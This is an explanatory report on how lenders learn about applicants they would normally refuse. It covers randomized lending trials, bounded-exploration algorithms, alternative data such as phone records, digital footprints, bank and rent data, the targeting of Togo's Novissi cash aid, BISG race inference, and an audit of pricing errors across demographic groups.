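A lender can also break the loop at its own expense by approving some people it would normally refuse. Computer scientists call this exploration, and they call acting on existing beliefs exploitation. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes credit scoring as an unavoidable choice between the two.

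The cost of lending in order to learn depends on whom the lender approves. Suppose it earns $11.11 on each $100 loan that a borrower repays and loses the full $100 on a default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 10%. Its records suggest that the street traders default at a rate of 12%, so it expects to lose about $222 on 100 loans to them. Their true rate is 8%, so it gains about $222 instead, and its estimate falls to 10%, low enough to continue lending. But it would lose about $3,300 on 100 loans to a group with a default rate of 40%.

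The simplest form of exploration gives every refused applicant the same small chance of approval, as Monedo did for its random sample. The results then represent everyone the lender refuses, but the lender has to lend to some of its riskiest applicants.

Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, propose exploring only just below the cutoff. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

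1. Estimate how scores are distributed among people who would repay and among people who would default, and set the cutoff that minimises wrong decisions.
2. Choose a reference score for defaulters, such as their estimated median. Set a lower bound so that, if the estimate is right, half of the defaulters between the bound and the cutoff score below the reference.
3. Approve everyone above the cutoff. Approve each applicant between the bound and the cutoff with a probability ε, and refuse everyone below the bound.
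4. When outcomes arrive, move the reference to the score that actually divides the defaulters in half. Update the estimate for repayers in a similar way, recalculate the cutoff and the bound, reduce ε, and repeat.

Suppose the lender believes defaulters' scores form a bell curve with a median of 600, and its cutoff is 660. The lower bound is then 540. If 26 of the 40 defaulters in the band score below 600, defaulters as a whole score lower than the lender believed. The lender lowers its estimate and, other things being equal, its cutoff, so some people just under 660 now qualify.

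Yang and colleagues prove that, without exploration, the lender overestimates both groups' scores even in the long run and tends to set its cutoff too high. With bounded exploration, the estimates converge to the true values. The proof assumes that each distribution has a single peak and only one unknown parameter, such as its centre, and that the chance of exploring never falls to zero.

In Yang and colleagues' simulations, giving every refused applicant a chance corrected the estimates faster and led to fewer wrong decisions. Bounded exploration did better when approving someone far below the cutoff counted as a more serious mistake. They also ran the algorithm on credit score data covering about 174,000 people, where it corrected estimates they had deliberately distorted. Another test used census data to predict income rather than repayment. One small group had only 1,080 members with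 the higher income, and the algorithm ran out of people before its estimate reached the true value. The researchers had to add artificial people to show that it would eventually have reached it.

The lender never lends to people below the bound and estimates their risk from the assumed shape of the curve. Someone with no credit file may have no score, and so no place in the band. The method therefore suits people whom a lender narrowly refuses better than most of the excluded population.

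### Starting with small loans

A lender can make a refused applicant a small loan before risking a larger one. Yang and colleagues treat this as a cheaper but less reliable test, because someone who would default on a large loan may still repay a small one.

Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would default on a $1,000 loan, but half of those 20 would repay a $100 loan. Lending everyone $1,000 would cost the lender $20,000 in defaults. Lending everyone $100 would cost $1,000 and identify 10 of the 20 bad risks. Of the 90 who repay, 10 would still default on a $1,000 loan. That is a default rate of about 11%, lower than the original 20% but still above a 10% cutoff.

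Yang and colleagues prove that, for bell-shaped score distributions, testing with small loans leaves the lender's next cutoff further from the ideal one, on average, than testing with full-sized loans. Small loans can still cost less overall, for instance when many applicants are bad risks and large defaults are much more expensive than small ones. A high γ, the paper's symbol for the chance that a bad risk repays the small loan, makes the test less accurate because more bad risks pass, although the paper describes a high γ as meaning an accurate test. It also makes small loans cheaper for the lender, because fewer people default on them.

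### Lending to people near the cutoff

Several lenders have randomly approved applicants near their cutoffs, mainly so that researchers could study how credit affects borrowers. The trials also show how well people repay when a lender would normally have refused them.

For *Expanding Credit Access* (2008), Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African lender that made four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. Its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. In late 2004, the staff assessed about 3,000 new applicants as usual, approving 1,405 and rejecting 705 as clearly unsuitable. They also rejected the remaining 787, but a computer randomly chose 325 of these for the staff to approve. Applicants with better credit scores had a 50% chance of being chosen, and those with worse scores had a 25% chance.

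Staff followed the instruction only 53% of the time, resulting in 172 loans. Of these, 71.5% were repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary loans to new customers. Karlan and Zinman estimate a profit of about $32 per extra loan, less than the lender made on ordinary loans, but caution that the exact figure is speculative.

With only 172 loans, the 95% interval for the repayment rate runs from about 65% to 78%. The rate also doesn't describe all 787 rejected applicants, because the staff turned down nearly half of those the computer chose at random and presumably lent to the ones who looked safest.

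Getting a loan also made borrowers more visible to other lenders. Applicants whom the computer had selected were 7.6 percentage points more likely than the other rejected applicants to have a credit score after one year, and 6.7 points more likely after two. Among those with a score, scores were about the same in both groups. In the lender's data, having a score raised the chance of approval by 19%, so one loan can improve a person's chances of getting others.

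*Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a second trial, in which a bank near Manila used software to score small-business owners from 0 to 100. The software rejected scores below 31 and approved scores above 59. It approved the rest at random, with a 60% chance for scores from 31 to 45 and an 85% chance for scores from 46 to 59. Neither the applicants nor the loan officers knew that some decisions were random. About 74% of first-time applicants fell into the random range, which gave the bank far more cases than a narrow range would have. A third of the resulting loans were late at some point, and the bank wrote off 7.4%.

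Because the bank set the approval chances itself, it could reweight the loans to represent all applicants in the range, and no loan would need a weight above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The German bank in the previous section had weights as high as 307. The Manila data are not perfectly random, since 351 of the 1,272 applicants whom the software approved never got a loan. Some withdrew, and others failed later checks. The researchers also dropped one branch, where an employee had altered the software's files.

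### When exploration loses money

Augsburg, De Haas and colleagues (2012), in *The Impacts of Microcredit*, studied a Bosnian lender during the 2008–09 financial crisis. Loan officers identified 1,196 applicants whom they would normally have refused but could imagine accepting. Each applicant had about a 50% chance of getting a loan. The loans averaged about $1,000, at an annual interest rate of 22%. The officers received about $6 for each of these loans, partly to compensate them for the risk to their bonuses.

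Many of the borrowers defaulted, a far higher share than among the lender's regular clients. The lender lost about $268 per borrower, or about $170,000 across roughly 630 loans. A guarantor would have had to pay that amount for the lender to break even. The result is hard to interpret because the defaults reflect both the borrowers and the recession. A lender that updated its estimates from this trial alone might refuse such people for years. The Bosnian lender, however, kept lending to many who had repaid, and 24.4% of the trial's borrowers got at least one more loan, compared with 16.3% of regular first-time borrowers from the same period.

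The South African loans made money because of their 200% interest rate, even though more than a quarter were not repaid in full. At 22%, interest from the borrowers who repay covers far fewer defaults. When a lender makes loans at high interest rates to gather data, the borrowers who repay bear much of the cost.

The largest of these trials included 46,937 new applicants to a Nigerian app that makes 28-day loans at 15% to 22% interest per month (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022, *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*). The app approved half of them regardless of credit score, unless it suspected fraud. It set the size of first loans at random, from about $3 to $35, and borrowers who repaid could gradually borrow more. Among 1,618 applicants who answered a survey, 7% of loans ended in default, but 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once, because many took several loans.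 These figures combine people above and below the usual credit score cutoff. Applicants needed a smartphone and a bank account, so the trial excluded people without accounts.

In these trials, random approvals let lenders see outcomes they would otherwise have missed, but the reported results don't show that a lender then corrected a mistaken estimate. The South African lender became part of a larger bank before it could use its results. The Manila bank planned to use its data to revise its scoring model.

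### What borrowers risk

The trials found both benefits and harms for borrowers. In South Africa, selected applicants were 11 points more likely to have a job 6 to 12 months later and about 6 points less likely to report hunger in their household. They also scored somewhat worse on a combined measure of stress and depression. Karlan and Zinman find this effect mainly among women. J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, a research centre's summary of the same trial, reports no significant effect on women, while men had more stress but fewer symptoms of depression.

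In a trial in Nigeria, automatically approving loan applicants noticeably improved their reported well-being after about three months. In *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) attribute this to gains among applicants who would otherwise have been refused. They found no large increase or decrease in income.

Lending in order to learn can harm households, as it did in Bosnia. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Access to Microcredit to Encourage Business Start-up and Participant Welfare*, less educated households that got a loan cut the food they ate at home by 15%, apparently because the loan was too small for the investment they wanted to make. Their 16- to 19-year-olds also became less likely to attend school, with a drop of 19 percentage points where the head of the household had only primary schooling.

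Average effects can hide harm to the minority who default. *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, a review by the research non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action, notes that causal studies of digital loans found no harm to recipients, while descriptive studies reported a rise in debt stress, overcharging and predatory collection. The South African lender reported defaulters to credit bureaus and could take them to court or have money deducted from their wages. A guarantee reimburses the lender for a default, but unless its terms say otherwise, the borrower still owes the debt and has the default on file.

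Small first loans don't remove this risk. The Nigerian app charges no late fee, but it bars defaulters from borrowing again. A trader who misses one $10 repayment because she was ill gets no second loan, so the lender never finds out whether she would have repaid it.

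## How proxies help and how they mislead

A lender that won't pay for new repayment data can look for evidence that already exists elsewhere. A market trader with no credit record may have years of phone records, a bank account that her takings pass through, or a landlord who knows whether she pays on time. None of these shows how she repays a loan, so a lender that uses them is relying on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one it can't observe. Proxies can also substitute for a missing outcome or an applicant's unrecorded race.

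Lenders use the term "alternative data" for information from outside the traditional credit record. The Federal Reserve sorts it into financial data, such as bank balances, overdrafts and rent payments, and non-financial data, such as education, type of phone or behaviour online. The Federal Reserve considers financial data more promising because its connection with repayment is easier to see. An overdraft on a bank account, for instance, is roughly equivalent to a late payment on a credit file.

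### Phone records

*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) studies a South American phone company that moved some customers from prepaid service to monthly bills, which in effect lent them about $30 a month. Only 34% of adults in the country had a bank account, but 89% of households had a mobile phone. The company wanted to learn about risk, so it chose customers from across the range of credit histories, including people with none. The selective labels problem is therefore less severe in its data than in most. Of the 7,068 customers who switched, 11% defaulted, which here meant paying a bill more than 15 days late.

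The researchers had the time, length and location of each person's calls and texts, typically for 16 weeks, but not the content. They counted events in many ways, such as calls by hour of the day or minutes spent with each contact, and summarised each set of counts by its average, spread, trend and regularity. This produced about 5,500 features. They favoured features with a plausible link to repayment, such as a monthly cycle in phone use, which may indicate a salary. No feature they highlighted had a correlation with repayment stronger than 0.16, so the models had to combine many weak clues.

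Among customers with a credit file, models using the bureau's data had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57, and models using phone records had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.76. The files were thin, and only 16% of customers had three or more institutions reporting on them. A bureau model can't rank the 15% of customers with no file, roughly 1,060 people, but the phone models did about as well for them, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.77. Among customers with no file, those the phone model rated as safe as the safer half of customers with files had a default rate of 6.6%. If the company had accepted the half of customers with files that a bureau model rated safest, 9.7% would have defaulted.

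The highest AUCs come from models trained on some customers from every week of the study, which could therefore learn what was peculiar to each week. When Björkegren and Grissen trained on earlier customers and tested on later ones, the AUCs of the two standard phone models dropped from 0.71 to 0.63 and from 0.76 to 0.60. Versions that compared each customer only with others who switched in the same week were steadier, scoring 0.64 and 0.59 on the later customers. The bureau models scored 0.55 to 0.58 on the same test. Phone records therefore still had an advantage for a lender that has to predict the future, but it was much smaller than the highest AUCs suggest.

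Commercial claims are harder to assess. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, describes the launch of a score that combines credit bureau data with phone metadata and text-message logs. The presenter said it outperformed three standard scores by orders of magnitude. That can't be true if the measure was AUC. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a standard score with an AUC of 0.6 beats guessing by 0.1, and a perfect score beats it by 0.5, only five times as much.

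### Digital footprints

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, tested information people leave just by visiting a website. They used 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that collects payment after delivery. For 15,591 of them, the credit bureau had too little history to score the buyer. The shop recorded ten features, including the buyer's device, email provider, time of purchase and typing errors.

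Some of these features strongly predicted default. About 0.9% of buyers with a credit score defaulted, but 5.1% of those who mistyped their email address did. Android users with a Yahoo address defaulted at 4.3%, compared with 0.36% of Mac users with an address from T-Online, a provider that sells mainly to wealthier customers. For buyers with a credit score, the score alone had an AUC of 0.683, the footprint alone 0.696, and the two together 0.736. Combining them helped because their correlation was only about 0.1.

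For buyers without a credit score, the footprint's AUC was 0.722 on the purchases used to fit the model and 0.683 on purchases held back for testing. For buyers with a score, the AUC on held-back purchases was 0.688. The footprint therefore ranked buyers about equally well whether or not they had a credit score.

These unscored buyers had little in common with the poorest excluded people. They were ordering furniture online, typically for about €320, and had passed a check for false identities and recent bankruptcies. The shop also used both the score and the footprint to predict risk and refused credit to anyone above 10%, so the riskiest applicants are missing from the data. Between 10% and 15% of the defaults were fraud. Fraudsters often create series of numbered email addresses, which may partly explain why a number in the address predicted default.

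### Bank accounts and rent

In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study by the American non-profit FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran (2025) matched credit files with bank transactions for 424,546 new credit accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. From the transactions they built 1,976 features, such as the number of days with a negative balance and the ratio of regular debt payments to income. A machine-learning model had an AUC of 0.799 with bank data alone, 0.883 with credit bureau data alone, and 0.885 with both.

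That gain is small, but most people in the sample already had informative credit files. The data included only about 2,000 people without a widely used credit score and 3,000 with a score but no more than two credit accounts. Zhao and Cochran don't report results for either group because the results would be unreliable. At the sample's overall default rate of 2.25%, the 3,000 people would have produced only about 68 defaults. Zhao and Cochran expect bank data to help people like these most, but their study can't confirm it.

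The results for people on low incomes are less encouraging. With a cutoff of 3% predicted risk, adding bank data to a traditional credit score lowered the approval rate for people with annual inflows of $51,000 or less from 41.4% to 38.2%, while the rate for everyone else rose from 69.7% to 71.5%. The share of low-income defaulters whom the model approved also fell, from 6.2% to 5.2%. A likely reason is that bank data include income and credit files don't. Low-income people in the sample defaulted at 5.0%, compared with 1.8% for others, so a model with income data will rate many of them as riskier.

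Zhao and Cochran estimate that bank data could make 18 to 40 million more American adults scorable. They start from 50 million adults without scores, a total that relies on the CFPB's original count of the credit invisible, which the agency has since halved. With the newer count, the total is 32 million, and the same assumptions about bank accounts give an estimate of roughly 16 to 26 million.

For small businesses, FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025) reports that adding bank data raised the AUC of a machine-learning model from 0.652 to 0.663. The gains were particularly large for owners with low credit scores whose firms were less than five years old. PYMNTS's *Fed Governor Points Lenders Toward Second-Chance Borrowers* reports that Federal Reserve Governor Barr recommended this approach in September 2026 for people with thin or poor credit histories, including those who have been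 in prison. The Federal Reserve cautions that many alternative-data models have not been through a full business cycle.

The table lists AUCs from these studies. The values are not directly comparable across rows because the borrowers, debts and definitions of default differ.

| Study and proxy | Credit data alone | Proxy alone | Both | Proxy alone, people with no score or file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
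| Björkegren and Grissen, phone records | 0.51–0.57 | 0.61–0.76 | Slightly higher | 0.63–0.77 |
| Berg and colleagues, digital footprint | 0.683 | 0.696 | 0.736 | 0.722 (0.683 on held-back purchases) |
| Zhao and Cochran, bank data | 0.883 | 0.799 | 0.885 | Too few people |
| FinRegLab, bank data for small firms | 0.652 | Not given | 0.663 | Not given |

Rent is a closer proxy than any of these for whether someone will repay a loan, because it is also a regular obligation. Toh (2026), in *Building Credit with Rent Data*, estimates that reporting rent to credit bureaus could substantially raise the scores of about 43% of American renters. The scores of another 17% would rise modestly or even fall. This estimate also depends on a proxy. The survey Toh used had no credit files, so she assumed that people had thin files if they rated their own credit score as fair or worse, or didn't know it.

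In a randomised trial, rent reporting raised the share of renters with a VantageScore by 12 percentage points, according to GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must-Have Amenity for Credit-Conscious Renters* (2025). Reporting had no statistically significant effect on their chance of reaching a "prime" score of 661, though the sample was too small to detect moderate effects. The comparison group was renters who had not yet started reporting, according to NLIHC, an American housing coalition.

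Neither result shows that the new scores predict repayment better. Much American policy favours positive-only reporting, in which the bureau receives records of on-time payments but not late ones. A tenant who paid on time in 18 of 24 months and late in the other six would have a file showing 18 good payments and nothing bad, just like someone who rented for 18 months and never paid late. The late payments are missing not at random, because they are left out for being late. Full reporting would remove that distortion, but about 28% of the renters whom Toh classes as having low or no scores had fallen behind on rent, and some of them would be worse off.

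Specialist bureaus sell another kind of alternative data, which covers online payday and instalment loans, loans secured on a car, and rent-to-own agreements (Guttman-Kenney, 2025, *Discussion of "Borrowers in the Shadows"*). Adding payday-loan records did not narrow the gaps in accuracy that Blattner and Nelson measured.

### When the same behaviour means different things

A proxy can predict well on average and still mislead about a particular group. In Björkegren and Grissen's data, regular cycles in phone use were among the strongest predictors of repayment. They point out that formal workers may be paid monthly, while vendors may earn their money on market days.

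Suppose salaried people whose phone use has no monthly cycle default at 18%, because the cycle often disappears when someone loses a job. Traders with no monthly cycle default at 8%, because their income never followed one. If the training data contain 900 such salaried people and 100 such traders, their combined default rate is 17%. A model that doesn't distinguish the two groups predicts 17% for the traders, more than double their true risk. Adding occupation as a feature would help if the lender has data on enough traders.

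### People who leave no usable trace

The people with the least financial data often have the least alternative data too. Going by World Bank figures, about 400 million of the adults without accounts don't own a mobile phone either. Zhao and Cochran dropped 31% of their original sample because the records didn't include a heavily used checking account with at least six months of history. Someone who earns and spends in cash would leave a bank almost nothing to analyse.

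Owning a phone doesn't guarantee a useful record. The phone company in Björkegren and Grissen's study selected people who used their phones more than average. To imitate lighter users, the researchers deleted calls and texts at random, and the models' accuracy held up until phone spending fell to about $1 a month. But a heavy user's record with some calls and texts removed may not resemble the record of someone who really is poor.

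Many people share a phone. Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock (*Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo*, 2021) analysed 1.5 billion calls and texts and found that 22% of SIM cards appeared in more than one device slot within a month. Sharing was most common among women, young people and people in rural areas. They consider the 22% figure a lower bound because it misses people who share a phone without changing the SIM card. They also cite a 2009 survey of Kenya in which 85% of people used a phone but only 44% owned one. If a woman borrows her husband's phone, a lender may attribute his calls to her or find no record of her.

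An aid programme can treat the lack of a phone as a sign that a household is probably poor. In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of 535 households in Afghanistan, the phone-based method selected households without phones first. This makes sense for aid, but a lender that drew the same conclusion would refuse those households loans.

### When people learn what counts

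Proxies can also stop working once people know that lenders use them. In Berg and colleagues' data, buyers who typed their names and addresses entirely in lower case were more than twice as likely to default as those who used capitals. But anyone can start using capitals for free, and the feature then no longer helps predict default. Buying an expensive phone to look creditworthy, by contrast, would cost more than most small loans are worth. Berg and colleagues note that a signal could even become stronger if imitating it is so expensive that only good borrowers find it worthwhile.

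Rent and overdraft records are harder to fake, since the way to improve them is to pay the rent and keep money in the account. Björkegren and Grissen suggest that lenders can reduce manipulation by choosing features that are hard to change and by using complex models. But a model too complex for applicants to game also leaves them unable to work out how to improve their scores.

People may also change harmless habits out of caution. Berg and colleagues worry that people might constantly try to look creditworthy online. They mention one lender whose model rejects applicants who write a lot about their souls on Facebook.

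### Features that stand in for a protected trait

American law bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other traits. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) explains that courts recognise two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but harms a protected group disproportionately, unless the lender can show a business need that no less discriminatory rule would meet.

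Removing race from the data doesn't stop a model from using it indirectly. Suppose two racial groups of equal size default at 10% and 5%, for reasons the lender's data doesn't record. Phone type has no connection with repayment within either group, but 80% of the first group and 30% of the second use Android, and the rest use iPhones. Android users will then default at 8.6% overall and iPhone users at 6.1%. Phone type predicts default here only because it is correlated with race, but a model without a race column will still rate Android users as riskier, including those in the second group, whose true risk is 5%.

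In 2017 the CFPB sent the online lender Upstart a letter saying that it did not plan to take action over the company's lending model, which used applicants' education. Several senators objected that education data could lead to discrimination against minorities. An analyst can test whether a feature works mainly as a proxy for race by checking whether it still predicts default among people of the same race, but most lenders don't have the data to do so.

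### Predicting an easier outcome

The label can be a proxy too. Björkegren and Grissen's models predicted who would pay a phone bill. The phone company cut off customers who didn't pay, but they could open a new prepaid account with a different number. Losing a number matters little to someone who already has a second SIM card, so that person may leave a phone bill unpaid but still repay a loan. A model trained on phone bills could learn to treat a second SIM card as a sign of a bad borrower, and training it on more phone bills would only reinforce the error.

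Berg and colleagues tried to check whether paying for furniture was a reasonable proxy for repaying other debts. They compared returning customers' credit bureau scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the scores the bureau gave them later. When the digital footprint implied a default risk one percentage point higher than the score did, the score later fell by about 0.75 points. The fall was 0.28 points after they adjusted for the tendency of extreme scores to drift back towards the average. So the footprint seemed to reflect something about creditworthiness in general, at least among people who returned to the shop.

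### Cash aid in Togo

A government aid programme in Togo offers unusually detailed evidence on proxy outcomes. When the pandemic began, the government wanted to send money to people in need but had no register of household incomes. Its programme, Novissi, started in April 2020 with people in the capital region whose voter registration listed an informal occupation. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* how they helped extend it to the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas.

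The researchers surveyed a representative sample of phone subscribers, matched the answers to the subscribers' phone records, and trained a model to predict poverty from phone use. The programme then paid the subscribers whom the model rated as poorest. (A separate model, using satellite images, ranked the cantons by wealth.)

The government wanted to reach people in need. Economists usually measure poverty by consumption, the value of what a household uses each day, but asking about consumption takes too long in a phone survey. The researchers therefore trained the rural model to use phone activity to predict the result of a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from easier questions. The formula captures about 48% of the variation in consumption, which is itself a proxy for need.

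The main measure of success is the exclusion error, the share of the truly poor whom a method misses. The programme could afford to pay 29% of people in the eligible areas, so the researchers counted the poorest 29% as poor. The national column below shows results for a simulated countrywide programme, based on an earlier in-person survey that did measure consumption.

| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, simulated national programme |
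|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Informal occupations (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Poverty probability index | No data | 40% |
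| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |

Of every 100 rural subscribers, 29 were poor. The phone model reached about 14 of them and missed 15. Choosing at random would have reached about nine, and paying the poorest prefectures about 11. The phone model was clearly the best of the methods available to the government for the rural programme. But in the national simulation, it was only two points better than choosing the poorest cantons, and slightly worse than choosing agricultural workers. The last three methods in the table need a recent register of households, which Togo didn't have. Aiken and colleagues add that a real proxy means test would do worse than the simulated one, because such formulas become outdated.

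The rural figures have two weaknesses. First, they cover only phone subscribers, and people without a phone couldn't receive the payments. If 15% of the poor had no phone, the true exclusion error would be 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53, or about 60%. Second, they use the proxy means test as the benchmark for every method. The phone model's correlation with that test was 0.38, and the test's correlation with consumption is about 0.69, the square root of 0.48. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the phone model's correlation with consumption is about 0.26, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from −0.40 to 0.93. In the national simulation, the researchers measured this correlation directly and found 0.45, which is better evidence that phone use tracks consumption.

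The original rule did worse than chance at finding the poor, but the government had designed it to reach people whom the lockdown had forced to stop working. A taxi driver in the capital could have had an average income in 2019 and none in April 2020. Judged against a survey from 2018 and 2019, paying him would count as a mistake. Whether the original rule failed depends on the programme's purpose, not only on how accurately it identified people with low consumption.

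When the phone model or its phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the poor fell by 10% to 14%, which nearly eliminated the model's advantage over choosing recipients by area. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that accuracy also differed between regions of Togo.

Combining proxies may help because they don't all miss the same people. In the Afghan study, the phone model also missed about 56% of the ultra-poor households that the consumption measure missed, so phone data could have identified the other 44%. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of this research, reports an AUC of 0.78 for the combined method.

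### Inferring race from a name and address

Checking a lender for discrimination requires knowing applicants' race. American mortgage lenders must record it, but Regulation B generally forbids other lenders from asking. Those lenders may ask applicants to volunteer it for tests of their own lending, but few do, possibly because they fear what the results would show. The CFPB has instead estimated race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address.

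BISG starts with P(r | s), the share of people with surname s who belong to group r. It then uses P(g | r), the share of everyone in group r who lives in a particular small area g. By Bayes' rule,

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / [sum of the same product over all groups]

Suppose that 50% of the people with a certain surname are Black, 40% are White and 10% belong to other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 30 of every million Black Americans, 6 of every million White Americans and 12 of every million others. (All of these numbers are invented.)

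| Group | Share with the surname | Residents per million of the group | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.5 | 30 | 15.0 | 81% |
| White | 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 13% |
| Other | 0.1 | 12 | 1.2 | 6% |

The address raises the probability that the applicant is Black from 50% to 81%. If she moved to a neighbourhood with 2, 12 and 6 residents per million, the products would be 1.0, 4.8 and 0.6, and the probability would fall to 16%. A Black applicant who moves to a mostly White area therefore becomes much more likely to be misclassified.

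The formula also assumes that, within a racial group, surname and address are unrelated. This assumption can fail when families from one country settle in the same few cities. People with surnames from that country are then much more likely to live in those cities than other members of the same racial group.

### How wrong labels distort a gap

In a hypothetical pool of 5,000 applicants, lenders approve 45% of the 1,000 minority applicants and 60% of the 4,000 others, so the true gap is 15 percentage points. An analyst assigns everyone to their most probable group and misclassifies 400 of the minority applicants, close to the error rate that Blattner and Nelson found in their own labels. The analyst also classifies 200 of the others as minority.

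If these errors have nothing to do with approval, the group labelled minority contains 600 people approved at 45% and 200 approved at 60%, an average of 48.8%. The group labelled as others has an average of 58.6%. The measured gap is 9.8 points, about a third too small. In general, with errors of this kind,

measured gap = true gap × (minority share of those labelled minority − minority share of those labelled others)

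which here is 15 × (0.75 − 0.095). The error could affect a legal case. A rule of thumb from employment law treats a ratio of success rates below 80% as a warning sign. The true ratio is 45/60, or 75%, but the measured ratio is 83%.

Errors in BISG are probably related to approval, however, because addresses are related to income. Suppose the 400 misclassified minority applicants live in richer, mostly White areas and have an approval rate of 60%, while the 600 correctly classified have a rate of 35%, and the 200 others labelled minority live in poorer areas and have a rate of 50%. The true approval rates are still 45% for minority applicants and 60% for others. But the rate is now 38.8% for people labelled minority and 60.5% for those labelled others, so the measured gap is 21.7 points, compared with a true gap of 15.

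An analyst can avoid the all-or-nothing labels by counting each applicant partly in each group, according to the probabilities, but this can hide a real gap in approval rates. Suppose 100 applicants have the same surname and neighbourhood, and each has a 50% chance of belonging to the minority. If 50 of them do belong to it, and the lender approved 20 of those and 30 of the others, the true approval rates are 40% and 60%. But because each applicant counts half towards each group, both groups appear to have an approval rate of 50%.

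A larger sample doesn't fix any of these errors, and the analyst can't tell from the inferred labels alone whether the measured gap is too large or too small. Comparing the labels with self-reported race in a sample can show how often they are wrong and whether the errors are related to approval.

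## How population averages mislead

A lender's predictions can be right on average and badly wrong for one group, even if the lender has millions of loans and complete credit files.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for 10,000 borrowers in the same score band. Two years later 1,000 have defaulted, so the prediction looks exact. But 945 of the 9,000 borrowers in the majority defaulted (10.5%), compared with only 55 of the 1,000 in a small group (5.5%). The model put the small group's risk at nearly twice its true level.

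The small group pays for the error. Suppose the lender loses the full $100 on each default and charges everyone in the band $11.11 in interest, just enough to break even overall. If it priced the groups separately, it would charge the majority $11.73 and the small group $5.82. At the shared price, it loses $5,000 on the majority and makes $5,000 on the small group. A majority borrower who repays saves 62 cents, while a small-group borrower who repays pays $5.29 extra. A lender that refuses anyone with an estimated default risk above 8% would refuse the whole band, including the 1,000 people in the small group, whose risk is well below 8%.

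If the small group makes up a share s of the band, and the true risks are r_m for the majority and r_g for the group, then

- error for the small group = (1 − s)(r_m − r_g), here 4.5 points too high
- error for the majority = s(r_m − r_g), here 0.5 points too low

The smaller the group, the more of the error falls on its members. Adding data until there were a thousand times as many loans, in the same proportions, would not change either group's error.

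### An audit of 79,251 loans

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, December 2025) audits a large American online lending platform for errors of this kind. The platform sets approvals and interest rates automatically. The researchers had every feature its model uses and the monthly repayments on 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019. The platform had estimated borrowers' race and gender from their names.

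Default rates alone can't show whether a lender treats groups fairly. Suppose a lender judges everyone's risk correctly and approves anyone with less than a 10% chance of default. Default rates will still differ if most approved borrowers in one group have risks near 9% and most in another have risks near 2%. Coots and colleagues therefore compared profits, because loans to every group should earn about the same return if the lender prices each loan correctly for its risk. They measured returns with the internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which the repayments are worth exactly the amount lent.

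| Borrowers | Lender's annual return | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | 13.4% | 20.2% |
| White | 8.3% to 8.8% | 10.7% | 19.4% |
| Hispanic | 8.3% to 8.8% | 12.4% | 20.3% |
| Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | 10.6% | 19.1% |
| Women | 9.1% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| Men | 8.3% | 11.8% | 19.7% |

Women paid almost the same interest as men even though they defaulted less often. Hispanic borrowers paid slightly more interest than Black borrowers even though they, too, defaulted less often. Relative to their risk, women got a worse deal than men, and Black borrowers got a better deal than other groups.

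Differences in risk don't seem to explain the gaps in profit. This lender aims for higher returns on riskier loans, so a group could be less profitable simply because it is safer. But the lender's profit targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so those loans should have earned more. The gaps also don't seem to arise because men and Black borrowers are better at turning down expensive offers. The same gaps appeared when Coots and colleagues estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested.

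The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same features, without race or gender. Its predictions matched the actual default rates of White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, and of men. The model clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. The lender's score probably has the same errors, because among borrowers paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers and women less often than men.

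Coots and colleagues can't say what causes the errors. They suggest one possible cause, which is that borrowers with the same income and credit history may differ in whether friends or relatives can help them when money is short.

The audit could not detect unfair refusals. A lender that turned away minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly would pass this test. The loans also ran through the pandemic, which may have made repayment unusual. The data on the smallest groups are also limited. For example, the sample contains the equivalent of only 356 American Indian borrowers, with about 43 defaults, which is too few to detect an error of one or two percentage points.

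### Why group membership corrects the risk but not the ranking

Coots and colleagues then trained a second model that also used the race and gender estimates. Its predictions matched the default rates of every group, but its AUC was 0.667, against 0.665 for the model without the estimates. The difference is well within the margin of error.

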